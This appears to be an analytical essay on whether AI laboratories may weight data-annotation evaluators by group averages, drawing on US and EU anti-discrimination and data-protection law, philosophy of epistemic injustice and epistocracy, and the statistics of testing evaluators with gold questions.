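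Attention checks also miss many of the people they are meant to catch. The Pew Research Center looked for bogus respondents, such as people who took a survey several times or approved of everything they were asked about. These respondents made up 7% of a crowdsourced poll and about 1% of polls that recruited people by home address, and most of them passed the checks for attention and speed.

A group's failure rate doesn't show how often its careful members fail. If young people pay less attention, some of their extra failures reflect real inattention. To measure wrongful exclusion, the laboratory would need another way to identify who was careful, such as their answers to its dose questions.

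The number of checks and the number of failures allowed also matter. Suppose careful people fail a single check 5% of the time in group A and 10% of the time in group B, and their failures are independent. A laboratory that gives four checks and excludes anyone who fails even one will lose 19% of the careful people in group A and 34% in group B. If it excludes only those who fail at least two, it will lose about 1% and 5%.

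### American law on employees

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It forbids employers to treat applicants or employees worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). A separate law protects workers aged 40 and over, and neither law lists education as a protected trait.

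An accurate group average is not a defence to a discrimination claim. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a pension fund that required women to contribute 14.84% more than men because women live longer on average and so draw a pension for longer. Nobody disputed the average. The Court ruled against the fund because many women would die sooner than the average man and would have paid more without receiving a longer pension. It added that employers may not use protected classes to predict individual performance. That seems to rule out giving female evaluators a lower starting weight because women averaged lower on gold questions.

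Chief Justice Burger dissented, arguing that employers should be free to use reliable statistics when they can't tailor a decision to the individual, and that nobody can know when a particular employee will die. But even he agreed that an employer couldn't refuse women heavy work just because women are weaker on average, since an individual woman can show that she is strong enough. Evaluators can likewise show that they are reliable by answering gold questions, so the dissent gives the laboratory little support.

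In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when they select people for jobs or promotion. If groups A and B were men and women, this rule would prohibit the higher cut-off for group B and the use of Phelps's formula to pull each applicant's score towards the average for their sex. If a test is too hard for a protected group, the rule also prohibits Aigner and Cain's repair, which was to add the missing points back, so the laboratory would have to rewrite the questions.

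American law largely bars employers from using a protected trait directly in decisions, even when ignoring it makes scores mean different things in different groups. A second doctrine, disparate impact, limits neutral-looking rules and dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. According to Justia's summary, black workers successfully challenged a power company for requiring a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests, neither of which the company had designed to measure ability to do the jobs.

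Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, a worker must first show that a particular practice has unequal effects on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer proves this, the worker can still win by identifying a suitable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb that effects are unequal when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. In the worked example, the pass rates are 60% and 78%, a ratio of 77%, so the test would attract scrutiny even though it treats good evaluators in both groups alike.

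The laboratory could probably defend a test made of dose questions, because the questions are samples of the job. A diploma requirement, which would exclude the father who left school at sixteen, would be harder to defend if a short test predicted accuracy better and excluded fewer people from a protected group. An attention check that people fail because of a line break would be even harder to defend.

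No reported case seems to have decided whether a reliability weight alone can be unlawful. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who complains of a discriminatory transfer must show some harm to the terms or conditions of employment, but that the harm need not be significant. Fewer tasks or lower pay because of a weight would presumably count as such harm, but a secret weight that affects only the training data might not, even though it could remove a whole group's views from the chatbot.

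### Federal enforcement since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against liability for disparate impact (reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). In it he told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing that liability, according to the National Law Review. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints under Title VII, then decided that by 30 September 2025 it would close all pending complaints based only on disparate impact, with limited exceptions. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that staff were to send the workers letters allowing them to sue within 90 days.

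The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026 and announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact violate the Constitution. It argues that the guidelines push employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. In its view, employers only need to show that a practice such as an aptitude test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. That standard is easier to meet than "business necessity", the phrase in the statute. The department also says that workers must prove that the specific practice caused the unequal results and name an alternative that would work equally well.

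Title VII hasn't changed. The law firm Epstein Becker Green stresses that the opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that the opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Workers who challenge a neutral test now have to do so largely without federal help, which is hard for someone who earns a few hundred dollars a month from annotation.

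According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking hiring tests for unintended bias. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers make such checks. If a laboratory stops comparing pass rates, it won't find out that a line break is removing phone users, and it will lose good evaluators.

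### Contractors have less protection

Most of this applies only to employees. The EEOC says that the anti-discrimination laws don't cover independent contractors, but that it can be complicated to tell who is one. Suppliers such as Mercor describe their evaluators as contractors, but that label isn't decisive, because American courts look at how much a company controls the work. Software that monitors an evaluator's computer might support an argument that the evaluator is an employee.

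A law from 1866, now known as Section 1981, fills part of the gap. *From Employment to Contract* (Tarantolo, 2006) proposed using it to protect contractors because it forbids race discrimination in making and enforcing contracts. The law firm Sanford Heisler (2020) says it "unambiguously protects independent contractors" and puts no cap on damages, but it covers fewer traits than Title VII and doesn't allow disparate impact claims.

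| What the company does | Employee, under Title VII | Contractor, under Section 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives someone less work because of race | Can sue | Can sue |
| Gives someone less work because of sex or religion | Can sue | Has no claim |
| Uses a neutral test that fails more Black applicants | Can sue if the test isn't justified | Has no claim |

A contractor who fails attention checks more often because of their layout would therefore have to rely on state law. The organisation A Better Balance (2021) surveyed all 50 states and found that only some protect contractors from discrimination, with rules that vary widely.

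Evaluators abroad have even less protection. According to the EEOC, the American laws cover US citizens who work overseas for American companies, but not foreigners who work outside the United States. Section 1981 protects people within US jurisdiction. A Kenyan in Nairobi who lost access to Remotasks would probably have no claim under these laws, even if the company had wrongly decided that Kenyans were unreliable.

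### European equality law

EU law protects contractors better. Directives from 2000 and 2006 prohibit discrimination at work because of racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation and sex, and they cover access to self-employment as well as jobs. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extended to a freelance video editor in Poland. A public broadcaster had stopped giving him work after he and his partner published a video promoting tolerance of same-sex couples. An evaluator who works regularly as a freelancer could rely on the same reasoning.

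The directives also prohibit indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Getting accurate dose answers is surely a legitimate aim for the laboratory. Whether a licence requirement is necessary would depend on whether a short test could work as well.

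European judges have ruled similarly to *Manhart* on the use of accurate group averages. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on reliable statistics. The law is more flexible about age, and employers can sometimes justify treating people differently directly because of their age.

EU discrimination law gives weaker protection against unequal treatment based on nationality. The race directive excludes such treatment, and in 2017 the Court decided that country of birth alone doesn't establish someone's ethnic origin. EU citizens have separate protection when they work in other member states. But a company that refused evaluators from Nigeria could argue that it had acted on location. Lawyers for the evaluators could reply that the rule was indirect race discrimination, but no court appears to have considered this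 for data work.

### Limits on using sensitive traits

Data-protection law can stop the laboratory before it calculates a weight. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits companies from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but it may not be enough, because European regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer's request. Sex, age, nationality and education aren't on this list, but the GDPR's general rules still apply to them.

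Data can also be sensitive because of what people can infer from it. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner involved sensitive data, because readers could work out that person's sexual orientation from it. No court seems to have decided whether evaluators' votes are sensitive too, but by the same logic, a file showing that an evaluator objects to every joke about Catholic pilgrims may reveal her religion. The votes that the laboratory collects on contested items would then be sensitive data, even if it never asks what anyone believes.

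These limits make discrimination harder to detect, because the laboratory has to know evaluators' ethnicity to find out whether a test wrongly excludes more good evaluators from one ethnic group than from others. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if nothing less intrusive would work. Its high-risk uses include recruitment and allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. A program that routes dose questions to evaluators it predicts to be reliable fits that description well. It is less clear whether a formula as simple as the log-odds weight counts as AI under the Act.

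The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A supplier that sells reliability scores to laboratories could be in a similar position if a low score effectively ends someone's work.

A newer directive on platform work deals with these practices more directly, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers self-employed people who work through digital platforms, and bans automated systems from processing personal data to infer traits such as ethnic origin, migration status, religion or political opinions. It also requires a human to decide whether to suspend or close an account. It should therefore prevent a platform from guessing an evaluator's ethnicity from their dialect and lowering their weight. Courts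 have not yet decided how far it applies to annotation, or whether a weight of zero counts as closing an account.

### Recruiting people for their views

The laws against discounting a group can also obstruct attempts to include one. Title VII lets employers select by religion, sex or national origin when the trait is reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. A laboratory that wants some religious people on the panel that judges jokes about pilgrims could argue that it meets this test, although judges usually read the exception narrowly. The exception doesn't cover race. DICES and the street-photograph study filled racial quotas with crowd workers, but a laboratory that did the same with employees would take a serious legal risk. Hiring contractors instead wouldn't remove the risk, because Section 1981 bars racial discrimination in contracts.

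Selecting people by their opinions may be legally safer in the United States, where Title VII doesn't mention political views. It may also work better, since in the study by Sap and colleagues, beliefs about racism predicted ratings of offensive posts far more strongly than race did. In the EU, political opinions are sensitive data, so a laboratory would need explicit consent or another exception before it could ask about them. Consent would more likely be real if people joined a paid research panel they could leave without losing other work than if a supplier required them to answer the questionnaire to be hired.

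## Is it wrong to discount a person because of a group?

A laboratory can weight evaluators lawfully and still wrong some of them. Philosophers disagree about whether it does so when it discounts people on the strength of an accurate group average. The case for discounting is short:

1. The laboratory should trust each evaluator's answers as far as the evidence supports.
2. Group membership is sometimes evidence about how often an evaluator is right.
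3. So group membership is sometimes a good reason to trust an evaluator less.

On dose questions, the laboratory starts with a reliability estimate of 70% for the father with no health qualification and 80% for a newly hired pharmacist. If both group averages are correct and neither person has answered a question yet, the laboratory seems to have no reason to believe anything else.

### Prejudice and reliable stereotypes

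Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, thinks that listeners should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She allows that relying on stereotypes about social groups can be "entirely proper", because listeners often know too little about the speaker to do without them.

Testimonial injustice occurs when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson, a Black man in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who is on trial in 1930s Alabama for raping a white woman. Her attacker led with his left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled. Prejudice still keeps the white jurors from believing him, and they convict him. In Fricker's view, they also wrong him as a person who knows things and can tell others about them.

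In *The Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, Maitra (2010) quotes Fricker's definition of a prejudiced stereotype as one whose holder resists counter-evidence because of a bad attitude such as contempt. Even a true stereotype can therefore be prejudiced, if its holder would have kept it whatever the evidence. A mistake alone isn't prejudice. Fricker imagines a philosopher who discounts a man's opinion on ethics because a website lists him under medical sciences, when he is actually a medical ethicist. She would call the mistake stupid but not unjust, even if the philosopher had searched carelessly.

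Of the three laboratories that set different standards for groups A and B, only the one that disliked group B would commit testimonial injustice under this definition. The misinformed laboratory made an innocent error, and the well-informed one made no error about the group.

Maitra thinks this excuses too many people. In one of her examples, segregated schools have left most Black people without the numeracy for accounting jobs. Arthur, who is Black, has taught himself the skills. Simon, an employer, relies on a stereotype that is accurate in their world, so he doesn't believe Arthur and won't give him a trial. Simon may feel no contempt, but Arthur loses as much as a victim of prejudice would. Other employers may reason like Simon, so Arthur can meet the same disbelief wherever he applies.

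In her view, whether it is unjust to rely on an accurate stereotype depends on the relationship between speaker and listener, what is at stake, and what else the listener could have done. A commuter who ignores a stranger's opinions does the stranger no wrong. But a police officer who dismisses a rape victim's report because she seems shifty, without checking further, does wrong her, even if people who seem shifty are usually lying. The laboratory has less at stake than the officer, but it asked for the evaluator's judgement and could easily check it.

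Maitra also counts it as prejudice when dislike stops someone from gathering evidence that is easy to get. Laboratory managers who refuse to test Nigerians because they would rather not deal with them can't excuse themselves by saying that good results would have changed their minds.

A defender of discounting can accept all of this. Arthur complains that nobody gave him a trial, and the laboratory can start its estimate of the father at 70% and still give him a trial. That estimate will be lower than the one for an equally good pharmacist for a while, but the father can close most of the gap.

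Fricker's account fits weighted votes less well in one respect. She says that credibility isn't scarce, since a listener can believe one speaker without believing another less. That is true of the laboratory's estimates but not of influence over a verdict. If the laboratory overrates the pharmacist, the father's share of the vote falls even though his own weight stays the same.

### Treating people as individuals

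People often object to being judged by a group average and ask to be judged as individuals. *Differences That Make a Difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and who tells a prospective employer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

Taken literally, her demand would rule out nearly every judgement about people. *Differences That Make a Difference* calls profiling a universal feature of human cognition, and Aigner and Cain similarly observed that a test score also puts people in a group. A laboratory that refused to generalise couldn't trust a pharmacy licence, or even use a person's last hundred answers to predict how good the next one will be.

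The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a more modest duty to use all the relevant information one can reasonably get. This duty permits the use of group averages and may even require it. A laboratory that has the father's ten answers and his group's average but uses only the answers is leaving out relevant information. But the duty would also permit, and might require, the use of race or sex whenever they predicted anything, and few people who ask to be treated as individuals want that.

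Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalisations but bases the duty on autonomy, a person's capacity to shape their own life. Anyone judging a person should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how that person has used this capacity, and shouldn't treat them as incapable of choosing for themselves. The pharmacist's licence and the father's nine years of measuring out medicine are both evidence of this kind. A laboratory that asks the father only about qualifications therefore fails in its duty to him, even if its average is correct.

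Eidelson's later article *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* argues that racial inferences need not be disrespectful and that respect can sometimes require them. For instance, if pharmacy schools once took only the most outstanding applicants from some ethnic group, an employer who ignored a pharmacist's membership in that group would underrate her achievement.

Both philosophers would object to a laboratory that looks at the group average and ignores everything the father has done, but neither gives a general reason not to start from the average.

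### Statistics and the particular case

Perhaps group averages are the wrong kind of evidence. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) describes a driver, Mrs Smith, who breaks both legs after swerving to avoid a taxi weaving across the road. She could see only that it was a taxi. The town has two taxi companies, and in MIT OpenCourseWare's version of the case, Red Cab owns 60% of the taxis. Red Cab is therefore more likely than not to be responsible, which is normally all that Mrs Smith would have to prove. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on this evidence.

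Thomson's explanation is that evidence about a particular case should be causally connected to what happened. If a witness remembers a red taxi, a red taxi probably caused the memory, but the number of taxis Red Cab owns has no such link to the accident. Similarly, the father's skill helps cause his correct answers to gold questions, but it doesn't cause his group's average.

Traits are harder to classify. Studying pharmacy causes skill with doses, and growing up in France causes fluency in French. But a particular pharmacist may have learnt little, and someone else may have learnt as much about doses by caring for a sick child as others do by studying pharmacy.

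*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts accept the witness's testimony but typically won't rely on the market share, although the chance of error is 30% in both cases.

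They trace the difference to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if its holder most probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. If the laboratory concludes from the father's missing qualification that he is a mediocre judge of doses, its belief is insensitive, and it will go on believing this even though he is excellent. His answers to ten gold questions would probably have corrected that belief.

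The usual reply is, correctly, that all evidence about people is statistical. Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the witness is fallible too, because about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus's will belong to other companies. Similarly, the laboratory can infer from a score of nine out of ten only how good people with that score tend to be. But the difference in sensitivity remains, because a person's answers depend on that person's skill, while the group average would be practically the same if that person lacked it.

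Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about sensitivity for its own sake, and they return to the issue under the name "knowledge-fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* They distrust statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If a bus company has to pay because of its market share, no matter who caused the accident, careful driving won't save it any money. Similarly, the workers in Coate and Loury's model have less reason to learn a skill when an employer relies heavily on their group to judge them.

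Assigning someone a reliability weight also doesn't require a conclusion about that individual. Enoch and colleagues say that nobody knows from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost, though betting against it can be reasonable. Likewise, the laboratory can give an untested evaluator a weight of 0.85 and an untested pharmacist 1.39 without believing that either is a poor judge.

But these bets become verdicts when the laboratory counts votes, because any difference in weight decides a disagreement between two people.

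### When mistakes about people are costly

In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a private club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Philosophers who discuss the case usually assume that nearly all the other Black men in the building were staff, so that the odds favoured her guess. Philosophie.ch (2022) sets out four explanations of what was wrong with it:

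- The woman ought to have believed that Franklin was staff, given her evidence, but ought not to have acted on the belief.
- Her belief was rational, but morally she ought not to have held it.
- Her belief was irrational because statistics never justify a belief about a particular person.
- Her belief was irrational because so much was morally at stake that she needed better evidence. Philosophers call this view moral encroachment.

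Rima Basu, Renée Bolinger and Sarah Moss have defended versions of moral encroachment. Basu argues that people can wrong others by what they believe about them, as well as by what they do. Bolinger argues that whether someone may accept a claim depends on the harm a mistake would do, and that mistaken inferences from demographic groups tend to harm the same people repeatedly. Moss extends the view to degrees of confidence, and thinks that we should often keep in mind that the person we are judging may be an exception.

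A simple calculation shows how costs could raise the standard of evidence. Let $c$ be the cost of wrongly dismissing a good evaluator and $b$ the cost of wrongly relying on a poor one. Dismissing somebody then has the lower expected cost only if the probability that they are poor is above

$$\frac{c}{b+c}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 90%. Bolinger's point affects $c$. If one laboratory rejects the father for lack of a licence, he loses one job, but if every laboratory uses the same rule, he can't do this work at all. If the laboratories made unrelated mistakes instead, those mistakes would be spread over more people.

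The main reply is that the harm a mistake would do doesn't change how likely the mistake is. People without a health qualification average 70% however much the father stands to lose, and a laboratory that raised its estimate for him to 80% out of sympathy would get more doses wrong. Defenders of moral encroachment can mostly agree. They can leave the probability at 70% and deny that it is enough to justify a settled belief about him, though this answer is harder for Moss to give, who also applies the view to degrees of confidence.

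Wrongly trusting an evaluator can do harm, just as wrongly dismissing one can. If the laboratory trusts a poor evaluator on the syrup question, the chatbot may tell a parent to give 7.5 ml instead of 12.5 ml, and the child will get too little medicine. That harm raises $b$ and lowers the threshold for dismissal. When both mistakes are serious, the laboratory has good reason to collect more evidence before deciding, and gold questions are a cheap way to do so.

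### A degree and gender, fluency and nationality

Suppose that on dose questions, doctors score five points higher than other evaluators and men score five points higher than women. If half the evaluators are doctors and half are men, the two traits are about equally informative. Most people would still accept a small bonus for doctors and reject one for men.

Some of this reaction is easy to defend. Unlike sex, medical training has a causal link to the skill, because it teaches people about doses. A degree also reflects years of the person's own choices, and Eidelson would give weight to those choices. Discounting women for their sex would also add to the discounts they already face elsewhere, a pattern that worries Bolinger and Maitra.

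But many people never had the chance to study medicine, so a bonus for the degree partly rewards family income. A doctor who has forgotten how to convert units still has the degree, so a belief based on it may not be very sensitive. A laboratory that can ask ten gold questions has little need for either bonus.

Fluency and nationality are easier to tell apart. Someone who can't follow a long answer in English will often misjudge it, so fluency is part of the skill the laboratory needs, whereas nationality is at best a clue to fluency. Suppose fluent evaluators are right 85% of the time and others 65%, and 80% of applicants from one country are fluent but only 40% from another. The national averages are then 81% and 73%. A laboratory that looks only at nationality would estimate 73% accuracy for a fluent applicant from the lower-scoring country and 81% for one who isn't fluent from the higher-scoring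 country, so it would rank them in the wrong order. A language test corrects both estimates, and knowing their nationality then doesn't improve them further.

However, the test has to suit the question. A Polish pharmacist with poor English may still solve the syrup problem, because it is mostly numbers. An interviewer who judges fluency by ear may also be reacting to an accent. Fricker notes that an accent can affect both a speaker's credibility and how listeners place the speaker socially.

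### Witnesses and voters

In all these arguments, the evaluator is like a witness, whose word matters as evidence. But some evaluators stand in for the public, as Coyne explained, and are more like voters. Nobody halves a citizen's vote because her group knows less about politics on average, although such gaps exist. The philosopher Jason Brennan lists some in *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020). Surveys find that, on average, rich people know more about politics than poor people, men more than women, and white people more than Black people.

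John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher, wanted unequal votes. Turner (2024), in *What justifies electoral voice?*, explains that Mill wanted to extend the vote to women and the working class, but exclude people who couldn't read or do arithmetic, paid no tax or couldn't support themselves. Better-educated citizens would get extra votes. According to *Rejecting Mill on Plural Votes* (2013), he thought the extra votes would benefit everyone, including people with only one vote. He also denied that they would insult those people, because he thought having a smaller say was different from having none.

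Mill required, though, that people with fewer votes be able to understand the reason and see that it was just, and that anybody who could show they met the standard get the extra votes. A laboratory fails this requirement, even on dose questions, if it keeps its weights secret or gives more weight to people with a licence without letting others prove their skill.

In his 2003 paper *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund accepts that education tends to make people better at ruling but still rejects Mill's scheme. (Epistocracy means rule by those who know.) He argues that a political arrangement needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject. Claims that some citizens are wiser than others, which he calls invidious comparisons, usually fail this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise.

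Even education may not be an exception, because educated people may have other traits that make their judgement worse. Estlund calls this the demographic objection. It can hold even if education helps everyone who gets it. Say 100 evaluators, half of them well off and half poor, have to spot answers about medicine doses that assume parents have something poorer ones may lack, such as an oral syringe. All the evaluators take a medical quiz.

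| | Passed the quiz | Failed the quiz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-off evaluators | 30 people, who spot 50% | 20 people, who spot 40% |
| Poor evaluators | 10 people, who spot 80% | 40 people, who spot 70% |
| Average | 57.5% | 60% |

Among both well-off and poor evaluators, those with medical knowledge do ten points better than those without it. But evaluators who passed the knowledge test do worse on average than those who failed, because most who passed are well off, and well-off evaluators do worse. Ingham and Wiens make this objection more generally, arguing that selecting voters for competence will often favour people whose other attributes make them vote less well.

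If the laboratory chose equal numbers of well-off and poor people from those who passed, the people chosen would spot 65% of the bad answers. Estlund finds this kind of correction insufficient. A government could balance the educated by race, class and gender, but the educated might also include more racists, which would be very hard to measure, or have some damaging trait that nobody has thought of. His objection holds if a citizen could reasonably suspect this, even without proof.

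Brennan replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that a concern for fair procedures doesn't lead to equal votes for everyone, and that some kinds of epistocracy wouldn't harm disadvantaged groups. In one scheme he has proposed, everybody votes, gives their demographic details and takes a political quiz. Statisticians then estimate how a public with the same demographic make-up would have voted if it had been well informed.

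*The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that even if restricted voting is unjust, universal suffrage is more unjust, because it subjects people to the decisions of an incompetent electorate. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* argues that the reasoning behind Estlund's objection also counts against democracy. If hidden flaws count against educated voters, they presumably count against any other electorate too.

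Estlund's objections have little force against weights based on answers to dose questions. Any hidden flaws that affect the pharmacist's arithmetic will lower her score on gold questions. A reasonable evaluator also can't complain of an invidious comparison when the other person gives the correct answer, 12.5 ml, more often. Brennan's demand for competence fits this case well, because the parent needs the right number. The demographic objection applies if the laboratory relies on a licence and never checks the answers.

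Estlund's objections are much stronger for the joke about pilgrims. The laboratory can't claim that secular evaluators judge the joke better without a standard that the Catholic evaluator can reasonably reject, and no gold question can settle whose biases matter. Under Brennan's scheme, statisticians could estimate what evaluators would say if they all understood what a pilgrimage is, but many evaluators would still disagree about the joke.

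However, evaluators aren't quite like voters, because most of the people who will use the chatbot are not on the panel. The five contractors represent those users only if the laboratory chose them to. Being hired doesn't entitle the Catholic evaluator to a say in how the chatbot treats religion, but she has a better claim if Catholics use the chatbot and nobody else on the panel represents them.

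Estlund doesn't defend equal votes in every case either. He isn't sure he would reject the arrangement that gives a Rhode Islander more power than a New Yorker in choosing the president. Similarly, the laboratory could raise a group's weight to match its share of users without claiming that its members judge better.

### Extra weight for people with experience

Standpoint theorists think some groups can know more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and Marx, and to the argument that workers were better placed than owners to start understanding capitalism. People on the margins may have "double vision" because they have to understand powerful people's outlook as well as their own. Standpoint theorists generally don't think belonging to a group automatically gives someone this advantage. But a Catholic might well recognise that a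 joke about pilgrims repeats an old insult a secular colleague has never heard.

If the laboratory doubles the weight of the only Catholic on a panel of five, her share of the vote rises from 20% to 33%, and each of her colleagues' shares falls from 20% to 17%. They could complain that the laboratory has discounted them for not being Catholic.

Estlund would agree with them. He rejects two claims as invidious comparisons: that rural voters have special insight into rural matters, and that victims of injustice know best what justice requires. Suffering may improve people's judgement in some ways and damage it in others. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* notes that social location could serve as a proxy for unobservable advantages, which makes the inference statistical discrimination, though in the group's favour.

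The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries about what happens in practice when people defer to someone because of their group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* he recalls a journalist who offered to give him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". According to Jacobin's *Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò* (2022), he thinks such deference caricatures marginalised people and gives too much power to the elites among them. In an extract that the Hannah Arendt Center published as *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, he adds that deferring by default can work against marginalised groups, especially in elite settings. His worry fits the study of reclaimed slurs by Chance and colleagues, whose participants came from professional networks in AI and still disagreed with one another.

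Raising a weight may also differ from lowering one. A group that listeners have long underrated may need a higher weight just to reach the level the evidence supports. Experience of a harm can also cause knowledge of it, so it passes Thomson's causal test more easily than sex does on dose questions. The moral stakes may matter too. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* examines racial generalisations that high stakes seem to make easier rather than harder to justify. For example, if ignoring a real threat is much worse than acting on a false alarm, a moderator may need less evidence before trusting someone who recognises the threat from experience.

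These reasons are strongest for knowledge that the laboratory could check. It can ask evaluators what a phrase refers to, as with the tweet about "a lemonade moment", and give more weight on such questions to those who know, whatever their group. This kind of test can't show whether a Catholic is better at deciding if the pilgrim joke is acceptable once everybody understands it.

Catholics may have another claim to extra weight there, because they are the people the joke would demean. Giving more say to the people a decision affects most doesn't imply that they are wiser, so Estlund's objection to invidious comparisons doesn't apply. But all Catholics share this claim, so it gives the laboratory no reason to prefer either evaluator when one Catholic finds the joke demeaning and another finds it affectionate.

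## Ways to gain accuracy without group discounts

The laboratory can avoid many of these objections by measuring people individually or openly deciding whose views it wants, instead of giving anyone less weight because of their group. Each approach has drawbacks and still leaves somebody at a disadvantage.

| What the laboratory does | What it costs | Who can still lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests each evaluator | Paid time on questions it can already answer | Good evaluators who have an unlucky test |
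| Limits how far weights differ | A little accuracy | The best evaluators, whose votes count for too little |
| Pays for trial work | Wages and reviewers' time | People it never invites |
| Infers one answer per group | Personal data about every evaluator | People who disagree with their own group |
| Reserves places for small groups | Extra recruiting | Groups without reserved places |
| States whose judgements count | A choice it has to defend | Any group it leaves out |
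| Publishes individual judgements | Some of the evaluators' privacy | Evaluators whom readers can identify |
| Trains for the worst-served group | Some benefit to other users | People in groups it hasn't defined |

### The price of testing everyone

Suppose an evaluator's true reliability on dose questions is $p$ and she answers $n$ gold questions. Her score will typically miss $p$ by about one standard error:

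$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table below is for someone who is right 80% of the time and so should get a log-odds weight of 1.39. Unlucky and lucky scores are one standard error below and above 80%. The costs assume that each question takes one minute and that pay is $24 an hour.

| Gold questions | Standard error | Weight after an unlucky score | Weight after a lucky score | Cost for 1,000 people |
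| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 1.99 | $10,000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.15 | 1.66 | $40,000 |
| 400 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 1.52 | $160,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many questions. After 25 questions, luck alone can give one of two equally good evaluators twice the other's weight. This gap is larger than the one between a newly hired pharmacist and an untested person without a qualification, but luck doesn't consistently put the same people at a disadvantage across laboratories.

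Testing graders takes far longer when the work is slow. Each professional comparison in *GDPval* took over an hour, so testing a grader on 25 gold comparisons would take more than three working days.

Gold questions also use up time that evaluators could spend on questions nobody has answered. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for numerical estimates such as prices. In their simplest model, each person's estimates are too high or too low by a constant amount, plus random noise. The laboratory measures that constant with $k$ gold questions and subtracts it from the person's other answers. If $r$ people answer each ordinary question and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error of the final estimates is

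$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Asking more gold questions shrinks $1/k$, but it also lowers $r$ because people have time for fewer ordinary answers. The best $k$ is roughly the square root of the number of questions each person answers, or about 20 out of 400. If people also differ in how noisy they are, the best $k$ rises to about 32. A method that also learns about people from their ordinary answers needs far fewer gold questions, but can do badly if its assumptions about them are wrong.

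This is only a rough guide for yes-or-no dose questions. It also minimises error in the combined answers, which doesn't ensure that each person is treated fairly. After 20 gold questions, the estimated accuracy of someone who is right 80% of the time still has a standard error of nine percentage points. A laboratory that wants to treat individuals fairly may therefore have to test them more than it would for accuracy alone.

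A system can decide how many test questions to give each person as it goes. The system in *Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) chose after every answer whether to test the person again or ask a question without a known answer. It calculated the value of each new answer as the expected information from that person, minus an allowance for uncertainty about their competence. A test question produced no new answer, but it could make the person's earlier answers more valuable by showing that they knew the subject.

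Quizz recruited unpaid participants through online advertisements. The advertising cost an average of $0.16 per answer at 99% accuracy and $0.12 at 95%. At 99%, it cost $0.02 for questions about disease symptoms and $0.54 for matching artists to songs. These figures depended partly on weak participants giving up early, which people are less likely to do when they are paid per answer.

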